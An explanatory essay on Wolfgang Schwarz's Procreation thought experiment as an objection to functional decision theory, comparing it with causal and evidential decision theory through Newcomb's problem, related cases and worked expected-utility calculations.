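# The Procreation thought experiment in decision theory

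## Three theories of rational choice and the problem that divides them

Procreation is a thought experiment in decision theory, the philosophical study of what makes a choice rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz introduced it in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and made it using the same theory of rational choice that he follows. If that theory had recommended against having children, there is a fair chance that he would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz argued that a man who follows functional decision theory must therefore have the child.

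Schwarz meant this as an objection to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed the year before in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Its rivals are two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory. The dispute between those two goes back to a puzzle about two boxes of money.

### Expected utility

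All three theories start from the same rule, which is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. An outcome's *utility* is a number for how much the person choosing values it, all things considered. An option usually has several possible outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that passing is worth 100 to him, failing is worth 0, and the effort of studying costs him 10. He has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 50% chance if he doesn't. Then:

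- studying: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80
- not studying: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

An argument from dominance favors one option because it beats the other in every possible state of the world. It is a good argument only where the choice makes no difference to which state obtains. Suppose a student reasons that studying for an exam is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does better to stay in bed. His argument fails, and he should study, because studying changes how likely he is to pass. The three theories disagree about what it means for a choice to make a difference to the state.

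### Three readings of "if"

The calculation used the probability that the student passes *if* he studies, and that "if" is ambiguous. Learning that one event has happened can raise the probability of another, even when the first has no influence on the second. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, since the coin may well favour heads, but the first toss does not affect the second.

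Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes this as "choose the most auspicious action". Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause.

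Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a person's way of deciding as a *decision function*, a mathematical rule that takes a description of a choice and returns an act. The same function can run in more than one place. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision function wherever anyone or anything computes it.

In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, each theory picks the act *a* that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

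- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, E( ) takes its expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and x is whatever the agent has observed. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out do(Act = a), the agent sets the act to *a* directly in her picture of the world, recalculates everything downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the last line, P stands for her probabilities and G for her map of what depends on what, so FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function for those beliefs and observations.

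The second and third lines differ in two ways. First, CDT intervenes on the agent's bodily act, while FDT intervenes on the output of her decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Second, FDT drops the condition "Obs = x" and makes what the agent has seen an input to the function, so she still considers possibilities that her observation rules out. Much of the trouble with Procreation comes from this second change.

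The justification for changing the output "wherever anyone computes it" is *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two things would vary together because both depend on the output of the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other because both depend on the same sum. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, what a scribe writes when copying the display of a calculator in Paris also depends on the sum, through the calculator. Levinstein and Soares leave open how alike two minds must be to count as computing the same function.

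### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. Some time ago, a predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only box B. He has since left. Dollars stand for utility.

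| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT asks what she should expect on hearing that she has taken one box, or two. One-boxing would be good news, since it would mean that the predictor very probably foresaw it:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

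She takes one box. A follower of CDT notes that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that it is full. Her choice does not affect p, so taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. This is the student's dominance argument again, except that here the choice has no causal effect on the state of the world.

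A follower of FDT reaches the same two figures as a follower of EDT, but by different reasoning. To predict so accurately, the predictor must have an accurate model of how she decides, which works like a second calculator doing the same sum. If her decision function returns "one box", the model did too and the million is very probably there; if it returns "both boxes", the million is very probably missing. She therefore compares an expected $990,000 for one box with $11,000 for both, and takes one box without having to believe that any signal travels back in time.

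People who reason in the first or third way therefore tend to leave rich, and people who follow CDT tend to leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this and reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They can even grant that a sensible person, warned early enough, would develop a disposition to take one box. On their view, that preparation is rational but the one-boxing it leads to is not, because by then the extra thousand is free. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that anyone can invent a game that rewards a silly rule, such as one where the predictor pays only people who always pick the alphabetically first option. Newcomb's predictor instead pays people for the act he expects, however they reason. That seems right, and it partly answers the charge that the game is rigged. It doesn't answer the causal theorist's main point, that once the boxes are shut, taking both yields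 more than taking one.

### When both boxes are transparent

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into box B. The predictor fills it if and only if he predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. She sees that both boxes are full.

CDT still recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 rather than the $1,000,000 from taking one. EDT now recommends taking both too. It favored one-boxing before only because that choice was evidence that box B was full. When the agent can see that the box is full, the probability that it is full is 1 whichever act she performs, so her choice provides no further evidence.

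A follower of FDT still takes one box. She evaluates the possible outputs of her function on the input "box B is full", and she considers every possible outcome of each output, including those in which box B is empty. If the output is "one box", then with probability 0.99 the predictor is right and fills the box, and she collects the million. With probability 0.01 he is wrong and she finds the box empty, in which case she may as well take the $1,000 in box A. If the output is "both boxes", she most likely finds box B empty and collects $1,000, and she gets the million as well only if the predictor makes a mistake.

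- output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- output "both boxes": 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she leaves $1,000 lying in plain view, on account of an empty box that she can see is not empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange and that most people who consider the case would take both boxes. Their defence is partly that followers of CDT and EDT, given advance notice, would commit to taking one box. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, since she knows that seeing a full box will make her take both, and they think a theory that leads people to pay to know less has something wrong with it. Schwarz considers the agent who is already in the room. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she will be $1,000 better off if she follows CDT. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*,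 also finds the one-boxing verdict highly counterintuitive.

Both sides calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether to compare everyone who enters the game or only those who face the same full box. A man deciding whether to have children is in much the same position as the woman looking at the million, because he already knows that he exists.

### Links that are only statistical

FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in the opaque boxes problem but different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

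If the people who smoke are exactly the people with the lesion, the figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT expects $990,000 given that she refrains and $11,000 given that she smokes, so she refrains, even though refraining doesn't protect her from anything. A follower of CDT smokes, because smoking doesn't affect whether she has the lesion.

This time the follower of FDT agrees with CDT. The lesion involves no model or prediction of her decision, so when she imagines her function returning "smoke" instead of "refrain", her chance of cancer stays the same. She therefore smokes, because she enjoys it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the link between smoking and cancer to a case where two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both happen to be pink, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

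A predictor can be reliable even if its prediction doesn't depend on how the agent decides. In an example from Levinstein and Soares, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because her decision has no bearing on the prediction. For FDT, then, a correlation is not enough, and one must show that it results from a shared function.

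The lesion example is weak evidence against EDT. Defenders of EDT respond with the tickle defence. Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this defence rests on the idea that sophisticated people can break such correlations by examining their own beliefs and desires. An agent who notices her craving has already learned whatever she could infer about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody would smoke in a population of people who follow EDT, so there would be no correlation. They recommend that philosophers replace the example with less contrived ones. It is still a useful illustration of a purely statistical link.

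### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a difficulty that the other two theories do not share. To compare two options, an agent who follows it has to suppose first that her decision function returns one act and then that it returns the other. But a mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If hers returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes", just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals anything other than 7336. Philosophers call a supposition of this kind a *counterpossible*, because it concerns what would be the case if something logically or mathematically impossible were true.

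CDT requires only ordinary counterfactuals. The agent may not in fact take both boxes, but it could have, and people reason about such unrealised possibilities every day. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the "main drawback" of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula requires a map G, which specifies what else would change if the function's output changed, and they have no general method for constructing it. They find some reassurance in the fact that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Schwarz doubts that this practice justifies their reassurance.

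The agent might try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a *different* function. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and gave it up, because the predictor has studied the function she actually uses. To keep his prediction in step with her choice, she would have to imagine him treating her real function as if it behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition. Kocurek is more hopeful. If "my decision function" means whichever function I happen to run, then it could have returned something else, since I could have run another one. The impossibility is a problem only for an agent who is certain which function is hers and remains certain while supposing a different output. Kocurek thinks few humans are in that position, though artificial agents with access to their own source code might be.

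The tamer question may be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is tracking the agent. It is much less clearly enough for Procreation, because if the son had run a different function, it would not follow that his father had too. For his choice to bear on whether he was born, the son has to suppose something about the theory itself, which would then hold for everyone who ever followed it.

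### Where the dispute stands

Most academic decision theorists defend CDT or EDT, and more specialists favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem than taking one. Levinstein and Soares, who argue for FDT, describe the two older theories as the leading contenders. FDT has been harder to publish. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and asked for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's version in 2020. Kocurek tries to solve FDT's problem with counterpossibles but is a causal decision theorist.

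Schwarz thinks FDT's followers act insanely in front of the transparent boxes. He admits this is a weak objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge a theory by how much utility its followers get, and Schwarz set out to show with Procreation that FDT loses by that measure.

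## The original case: a father who probably followed the same theory

Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception for Yudkowsky and Soares because they were well known outside academia. He wanted to explain why their theory had a hard time in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thought it was wrong. Procreation is part of his case against the theory, and comes near the end of a discussion of what it means for followers of one theory to "do better" than followers of another.

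That discussion starts with a blackmail case. A man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. A follower of CDT pays the dollar and avoids ruin. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse, and faces ruin. Schwarz calls refusing insane, but he accepts that refusers do well in one sense, because a disposition that keeps blackmailers away is a real benefit. An engineer building an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime should take that benefit into account.

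The engineer's argument seems to fail in Procreation. When a follower of FDT considers staying childless, he supposes that everyone who ever faced the same choice and followed FDT also stayed childless, including people his own dispositions never affected. The blackmailer studies his victim and Newcomb's predictor studies the player, but a father deciding whether to have a child cannot study a son who does not exist yet. Giving the son a different disposition would not make him any less likely to have been born. So when the son has a child of his own, he gains nothing even by the engineer's standard, and he becomes miserable.

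### What the man knows and what he only suspects

The man in the story is certain of three things:

- A child would make his life miserable.
- He would rather live miserably than never have existed, and would like best to live happily without a child.
- He exists, so his father did have a child.

He has reason to believe two more things, without being certain of either:

- His father faced exactly the same choice.
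- His father followed FDT.

He infers that if FDT recommended against having children, there is "a significant probability" that he would not exist. Schwarz gives no figures. If h is the utility of the happy childless life, m is the utility of the miserable life with a child, and 0 is the utility of never existing, then h > m > 0. The man thinks his miserable life would be better than none, though one can doubt that this is ever true of a miserable life.

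As Schwarz wrote the case, a man can exist and stay childless, because his father may have followed some other theory or looked forward to having children. Two readers who commented on the essay overlooked this uncertainty and concluded that the case was impossible. One of them, in January 2019, assumed that the father was certain to act as the son does, and Schwarz replied that he had meant all his cases to be "non-deterministic". The other argued in October 2022 that a father who really faced this choice would have stayed childless, because his own existence did not depend on it. Schwarz answered that he had only given the son reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, which leaves open the possibility that he didn't.

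### Why followers of CDT and EDT stay childless

Heighn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, put numbers on the case in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 and a life with children $100,000, with dollars again standing for utility.

For a follower of CDT the father's choice is decades in the past and nothing can alter it. He compares the two lives that are open to him:

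- have the child: $100,000
- stay childless: $1,000,000

He stays childless. He would do so even if he ignored the fact that he exists and assigned only a probability q to having been born. His act makes no difference to q, so having a child would be worth q × $100,000 and staying childless would be worth q × $1,000,000, still ten times as much.

A follower of EDT reaches the same two figures, as long as he counts his own existence as something he has observed. If he and his father tend to think alike, staying childless may well be evidence that his father had some special reason for having a child. But it can't be evidence about whether he himself exists, since he is already certain that he does. He is in the same position as the woman who can see the million dollars in the box. Schwarz, replying to the reader in 2022, said the case was straightforward to analyse in both CDT and EDT.

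There is another version of EDT, however, in which the agent does not update on what he has observed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on LessWrong, sets out the difference. An *updateful* agent picks the act that is best given everything he knows when he acts. An *updateless* one picks the policy that looks best from some prior standpoint, before he has learned anything about his situation. For the son, that standpoint is one from which he doesn't yet know whether he will be born. Suppose that, seen from there, he has a 99% chance of being born given that he is someone who would have the child, and a 1% chance given that he is someone who would not:

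- have the child: 0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $99,000
- stay childless: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

Now he has the child, but the result depends on how strong the correlation is. If the two chances were 60% and 40%, he would compare $60,000 with $400,000 and stay childless. He also cares less than a follower of FDT about where the correlation comes from. It can be enough for him that sons tend to take after their fathers in temperament, even if no decision function links them.

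The LessWrong essay calls "How likely was I to exist?" a strange question to have to answer, and it defends updateful EDT. It argues that an agent who can commit to a policy in advance should often do so, but an agent who never had that chance has no reason to decide as though he were still at the earlier point. This applies especially strongly to Procreation because nobody can make commitments before he is conceived, whereas a player in Newcomb's game might have heard about it beforehand.

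### Why a follower of FDT has the child

A follower of FDT also considers what his father did, since his father probably computed the same decision function. Heighn gives the son a 0.99 chance of existing if the function returns "have the child" and 0.01 if it returns "stay childless", so the sums are the same as for the updateless follower of EDT: $99,000 for having the child and $10,000 for staying childless. He has the child. Heighn accepts this verdict and thinks it correct, since it is the better of the two options as FDT counts them. (Heighn also writes that CDT earns $990,000 more than FDT here. The figures actually put the gap at $901,000, or $900,000 between two men who both exist.)

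The father resembles the twin in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma more than he resembles the predictors in their other examples. In this dilemma, a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because her act can't influence her twin's and defecting always pays $1,000 more. A follower of FDT cooperates, because she and her twin are going through the same reasoning and so will make the same choice, and she would rather they both get $1,000,000 than $1,000.

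The father resembles a twin who made his choice a generation ago, except that the son knows what his father did, while the woman doesn't know what her twin has done. That is why a follower of EDT, who cooperates with the twin, ordinarily disagrees with FDT about Procreation. FDT's verdict depends both on a link between the son's choice and his father's and on the son setting aside the fact that he was born.

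*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT in just this way, as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. It treats the various theories as methods of working out the expected utility of following a rule, some of which take the current observation as given and some of which do not. Separating the two ingredients shows what each contributes to Procreation:

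| What the agent lets vary with his choice | If he takes his existence as given | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only what his act causes | Stays childless (CDT) | Stays childless |
| Everything correlated with his act | Stays childless (the usual EDT) | Has the child, if the correlation is strong enough (updateless EDT) |
| Everything that depends on his decision function | Stays childless | Has the child, if his father probably shared the function (FDT) |

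Everyone in the middle column stays childless. A man who accepted subjunctive dependence, and believed that a single function produced both his choice and his father's, would still stay childless if he took his own existence as given. So Procreation is an objection to how FDT handles observations at least as much as to the idea that one function can determine two people's acts.

### How sure the son must be about his father

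With Heighn's 0.99 and 0.01, the son is nearly certain that his father ran the same function, while in Schwarz's version he only has "reason to believe" it. Neither writer gives a general condition for how strong that reason must be, but one is easy to derive.

Let r be the probability that the father faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so that his act matches whatever the theory recommends. To begin with, suppose that a father who doesn't fit that description is certain to have a child. Then:

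- If the output is "have the child", the son exists either way. A father who followed the theory had a child because of it, and any other father had one anyway. The expected utility is m.
- If the output is "stay childless", the son exists only if his father did not fit the description, which has probability 1 − r. In that event he is happy. The expected utility is (1 − r) × h.

A follower of FDT therefore has the child only when m is greater than (1 − r)h, or equivalently when r is greater than 1 − m/h. With $1,000,000 for h and $100,000 for m, r has to be above 0.9:

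| r | Have the child | Stay childless | What a follower of FDT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $500,000 | Stays childless |
| 0.8 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Stays childless |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Either |
| 0.95 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Has the child |
| 0.99 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Has the child |

Schwarz moves too quickly from "a significant probability that I wouldn't exist" to the conclusion that FDT recommends having the child. An 80% chance that one's father followed FDT is surely significant, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion.

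Schwarz can easily close the gap by stipulating a higher r. He gave a similar reply about blackmail in 2022, when a reader pointed out that a follower of FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that there is still a possible case in which the blackmailer is highly but not perfectly reliable and FDT recommends refusing to pay $1. Likewise, for any positive m there is some r short of certainty at which FDT recommends having the child.

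But the condition does limit how bad the result can be. It can be rearranged as h − m < r × h, where the left side is what the man gives up by having the child. So a man who follows FDT never sacrifices a larger share of the value of a happy life than the probability that his father shared his theory. If r is 0.3, he will have the child only if he loses less than 30% of that value. The example is troubling because he gives up nearly all of it, and he does that only if he is nearly certain that his father shared his theory.

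### What his existence tells him about his father

Schwarz adds that the son's reasoning "(incrementally) confirms" the hypothesis that his father used FDT in the same situation, meaning that it makes the hypothesis more probable, perhaps only a little. The son knows that his father had a child. If FDT recommends having a child, a father who followed it would certainly have had one, while a father who followed some other theory might not have.

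Suppose the son starts out thinking it equally likely that his father did or did not fit the description, and that a father who didn't would have had a child half the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that he did, in light of the fact that the son was born:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

His confidence rises from 50% to about 67%. Had he started at 10%, it would have risen to about 18%, leaving the hypothesis improbable. His existence supports the hypothesis only because FDT recommends having the child. If FDT recommended staying childless, his existence would show that his father had not both faced this choice and followed FDT.

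This example drops the assumption that every other father is certain to have a child. If they all were, fathers of both kinds would have had children, and the son's existence would tell him nothing about which kind his was. Dropping it also changes the threshold. Let b be the probability that a father who doesn't fit the description has a child. The two expected utilities become:

- have the child: (r + (1 − r)b) × m
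- stay childless: (1 − r)b × h

If b is one half, r must be above about 0.82 with Heighn's values for the two lives, instead of 0.9. The threshold falls because a son whose father did not share his theory now has only an even chance of having been born, so the expected benefit of staying childless is smaller. Heighn's two chances of existing match this version exactly if r is 0.98 and b is one half.

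The son should use his prior probability that his father followed FDT, r, even though his existence is evidence for a higher one. As Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory, a follower of FDT does not respond to an observation by conditioning his probabilities on it. The calculation also includes outcomes in which the son was never born, so if he updated r, he would be using his existence to form one number and ignoring it everywhere else. Suppose r is 0.75 and b is one half. Having the child is then worth $87,500 and staying childless $125,000, so he stays childless. If he updated on his existence, r would rise to about 0.86, above the threshold of 0.82, and he would have the child.

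### Misery for nothing?

Suppose r is high enough for a son, and he has the child. He is alive, and nothing he does can change the fact that he was born. He knows how his life would go with and without the child, and he chooses the life he considers worse. Whatever he cares about on the child's behalf is already included in m, so he isn't making a sacrifice for someone else. His father's decision was made long ago. It is very hard to say what the son gains by making himself miserable.

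*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the general form of this complaint as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. When a person is certain of the state of the world and of what each option will yield, he should take the option that yields the most. MacAskill's example is a choice between a box with a live bomb in it and an empty box that costs $100 to take. A predictor who almost never errs put the bomb there because she expected the person to pay the $100. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. The son isn't quite certain of the state of the world, because he doesn't know which theory his father followed. But each life is worth the same to him whichever theory that was, so his uncertainty gives him no reason to choose the worse one, and MacAskill allows that similar principles could do without strict certainty.

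The blogger omnizoid applies the complaint directly to Procreation in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Omnizoid argues that FDT may be a good account of what kind of agent it is beneficial to be, but that a theory of rational choice has to tell a person what to do in the situation he is in. On this view, once he exists, the proportion of agents like him who get to exist no longer matters to him, and he has no reason to pass up the "free value" of staying childless.

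Defenders of FDT reply that this objection ignores the father's use of the same decision procedure. In the comments under *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn describes a procedure that runs first in the father and, if it returns "have the child", runs again in the son. If it returns "stay childless", it returned that in the father too, so there is no son to enjoy the happy life. On this view, a man whose father followed FDT could never have been happy and childless by following FDT himself. That would require a single function to give two answers to the same question. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the causal theorist's reasoning in Newcomb's problem, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

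The son might reason that FDT obviously recommends having children, that his father complied, and that he can now stay childless and keep the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, in which a follower of FDT is tempted to take both boxes because she is sure that she is a one-boxer and that the million is there. They reply that she would take both only if FDT itself returned "both boxes", and then the million would probably be missing. By the same reasoning, if the son stays childless, his father probably did as well.

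Supporters of this way of thinking have a favourite case, Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. If she follows CDT or EDT, she will see no reason to pay once she is safe in the city. The driver can tell this beforehand, so he leaves her to die. Many people feel that she should pay, even though she already has what she wanted. If already being in the city is a bad excuse for keeping the money, then perhaps already existing is a bad excuse for staying childless.

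The comparison is weaker than it looks because the father, unlike the driver who reads the woman's face, read nothing about his son. The woman can also form a sincere intention to pay before the driver decides, and a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself at that point if she could. The son had no such chance before his father decided. When a reader suggested replacing Procreation with the hitchhiker, omnizoid pointed to this difference in the comments under a further reply, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. So someone can think the woman should pay, because she resolved to or because she owes the driver her life, without having to think the son should have the child.

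The calculator comparison also depends on r. It fits if the father was certainly working on the same problem by the same method. If r is 0.95, there is one chance in twenty that he wasn't. In that case the son could have stayed childless and been happy, and he has made himself miserable for nothing even by FDT's own reckoning. A defender can accept this as a drawback of a policy that does well on average. But the average includes possible sons who were never born, and the two sides disagree about whether the living son should care about them. In the same further reply, omnizoid insists that people only make decisions after they exist, and that from then on there is no chance that they won't have existed.

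One suggestion for bridging the gap is that the person deciding can't be sure he is real. A LessWrong user called dxu proposed this about blackmail, and a reader relayed it to Schwarz. Dxu argued that someone who refuses to pay is very likely just a hypothetical version of himself, whose response determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's idea has some plausibility in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor might run a detailed simulation of the player, and the player might wonder whether she is the simulation. Nobody simulated the son in Procreation. The only other person who may have gone through his reasoning is his father, and the son knows that he is not his father.

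## Changing the values: is a miserable life better than none?

Under FDT, the son should have the child only because he ranks even the miserable life above never existing (h > m > 0). Setting the value of non-existence at zero is only a convention, since adding $1,000,000 to all three values would not change how the acts compare. The recommendation depends on whether he values the miserable life above or below non-existence, and by how much.

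Let n be the utility of never existing, whatever that may be. In the simple version, where a father who didn't share the son's choice and theory was certain to have a child, a follower of FDT now has the child only if

m > r × n + (1 − r) × h

The right-hand side is a weighted average of n and h. The man prefers the happy life to the miserable one, so h is greater than m. If n is at least as great as m, the average can't be lower than m, and FDT gives him no reason to have the child, however sure he is about his father.

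For a follower of CDT, n drops out altogether, even if he again assigns only a probability q to having been born:

- have the child: q × m + (1 − q) × n
- stay childless: q × h + (1 − q) × n

The last terms are identical, so staying childless is better by q × (h − m) whatever n is. He stays childless whether he considers never existing a catastrophe or a blessing. A follower of the usual EDT, who is certain he exists and gives n no weight, also stays childless.

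### Other rankings

The table uses Heighn's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 from *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, and the happy life is worth $1,000,000 in every row:

| How he ranks the miserable life | FDT: have the child | FDT: stay childless | What a follower of FDT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than never existing (m = $100,000, n = 0) | $99,000 | $10,000 | Has the child |
| Worse than never existing (m = −$100,000, n = 0) | −$99,000 | $10,000 | Stays childless |
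| Exactly as good as never existing (m = n = 0) | $0 | $10,000 | Stays childless |
| Not comparable, because never existing has no value | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Stays childless |

If a miserable life is worse than none, the chance of never existing, which counted against staying childless in the original case, now counts in favor of it. Staying childless gives the man a better life if he exists and a good chance of avoiding a life he would rather not have had.

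A slight preference for the miserable life over none isn't enough. At these odds, m has to be above about $10,100, or roughly 1% of the value of the happy life, so it matters that Schwarz wrote that the man "highly" values existing.

The third row describes one kind of indifference. A man might go further and say that he is indifferent to never having existed, meaning that no life he could have had is better or worse than none. He can't consistently say this about both the happy life and the miserable life, because they would then be equally good, and he prefers the happy one. So he still has to give n a value relative to m and h. If that value is anywhere from m to h, inclusive, FDT gives him no reason to have the child.

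The last row needs more care, because having no value is different from having a value of zero. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, holds that nothing has value for a person who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value". Suppose the son agrees and leaves the outcomes in which he was never born out of his sums. He gets $99,000 and $10,000 again, because leaving a term out has the same effect as entering it as zero. To give those outcomes no value, he must also divide each sum by the probability that remains, 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. He then compares $100,000 for having the child with $1,000,000 for not having it, as a follower of CDT does, and chooses not to have it. He could instead decide that an outcome without a value makes the two options impossible to compare, in which case FDT recommends neither.

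FDT's recommendation thus depends on a fact about the man that the theory doesn't supply. One reader commented on Heighn's essay that someone who thinks FDT does better here must argue that people should care how many branches (different ways things might have gone) they exist in. The reader thought that caring about this was arguably just a preference.

### Preferring to exist and benefiting from it

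A reader commenting on Schwarz's essay in 2019 restated the man's premise as "A miserable life is better than not existing". That could mean that such a life is still worth living, that existing is better for the man than never existing, or only that he prefers worlds that contain him. Schwarz states only the preference, which is all the calculation requires.

In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl (2017) adopts the view that a life is worth living if the things in it that are good for the person outweigh the things that are bad for him. This test doesn't require comparing the life with non-existence. Earl calls a person "miserable" if his life is not worth living. Schwarz doesn't say whether his man is miserable in that sense, and he doesn't need to. Suppose the bad things in the man's life outweigh the good by $50,000, but he values existence itself at $150,000. Then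 m is $100,000, and FDT still recommends having the child.

People often prefer things that make them worse off. In an example from *Pessimism and Procreation*, you wake your sick father in the night to watch a meteor shower. He loses sleep he badly needs, his symptoms get worse, and he misses a sunrise that would have been just as beautiful. He may still be glad you woke him, perhaps because you would have been lonely or because he treasures that particular memory. The paper argues that people can be glad to have been born in the same way, even if life is on balance bad for them. If that is right, the man's preference for existing doesn't show that he benefits from it.

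Conversely, someone can have an excellent life and not mind the thought of a world without him. A reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 post by the LessWrong user HonoreDB, imagined being an impartial AI that cared only about doing what is right. The reader thought such an AI wouldn't care about never having existed, since someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead.

HonoreDB's post is about a different case in which a person's existence seems to depend on his choice. HonoreDB notes that some people would hate to cease existing but "wouldn't mind ceasing to have ever existed", and thought this distinction was probably useful. He didn't share the attitude, though, and guessed that most readers would also rate a universe more highly if it contained them.

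This distinction matters for Procreation because it is easy to mistake a fear of death for the preference that the case requires. A living man has plans, attachments and a strong wish to carry on, which give him reason not to die. But the son won't die if he stays childless. Under FDT, he has to weigh a history in which he never existed and so never had any plans to interrupt. Someone who would fight hard for another year of a miserable life might, on reflection, put n above m. I suspect that "I would rather exist miserably than not at all" initially seems plausible largely because people picture the end of a life that has already begun.

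### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

A defender of FDT who wants to say that the son *gains* something by having the child has to answer whether a miserable life is better than none, although the calculation itself doesn't require an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether it even makes sense to compare the two.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended the view that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. One objection is that a benefit must leave a person better off than he would otherwise have been, and someone who never existed wouldn't have been badly off. Parfit replied that by this standard saving a man's life doesn't benefit him either, since the dead aren't badly off. The objector could adopt a weaker rule, that an act benefits someone only if it is better for him than the alternative. Under this rule, saving a life can be a benefit but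 starting one still can't. Parfit saw no need to accept the rule. He asked why he must deny that starting his life benefited him if saving it just after it started would have benefited him.

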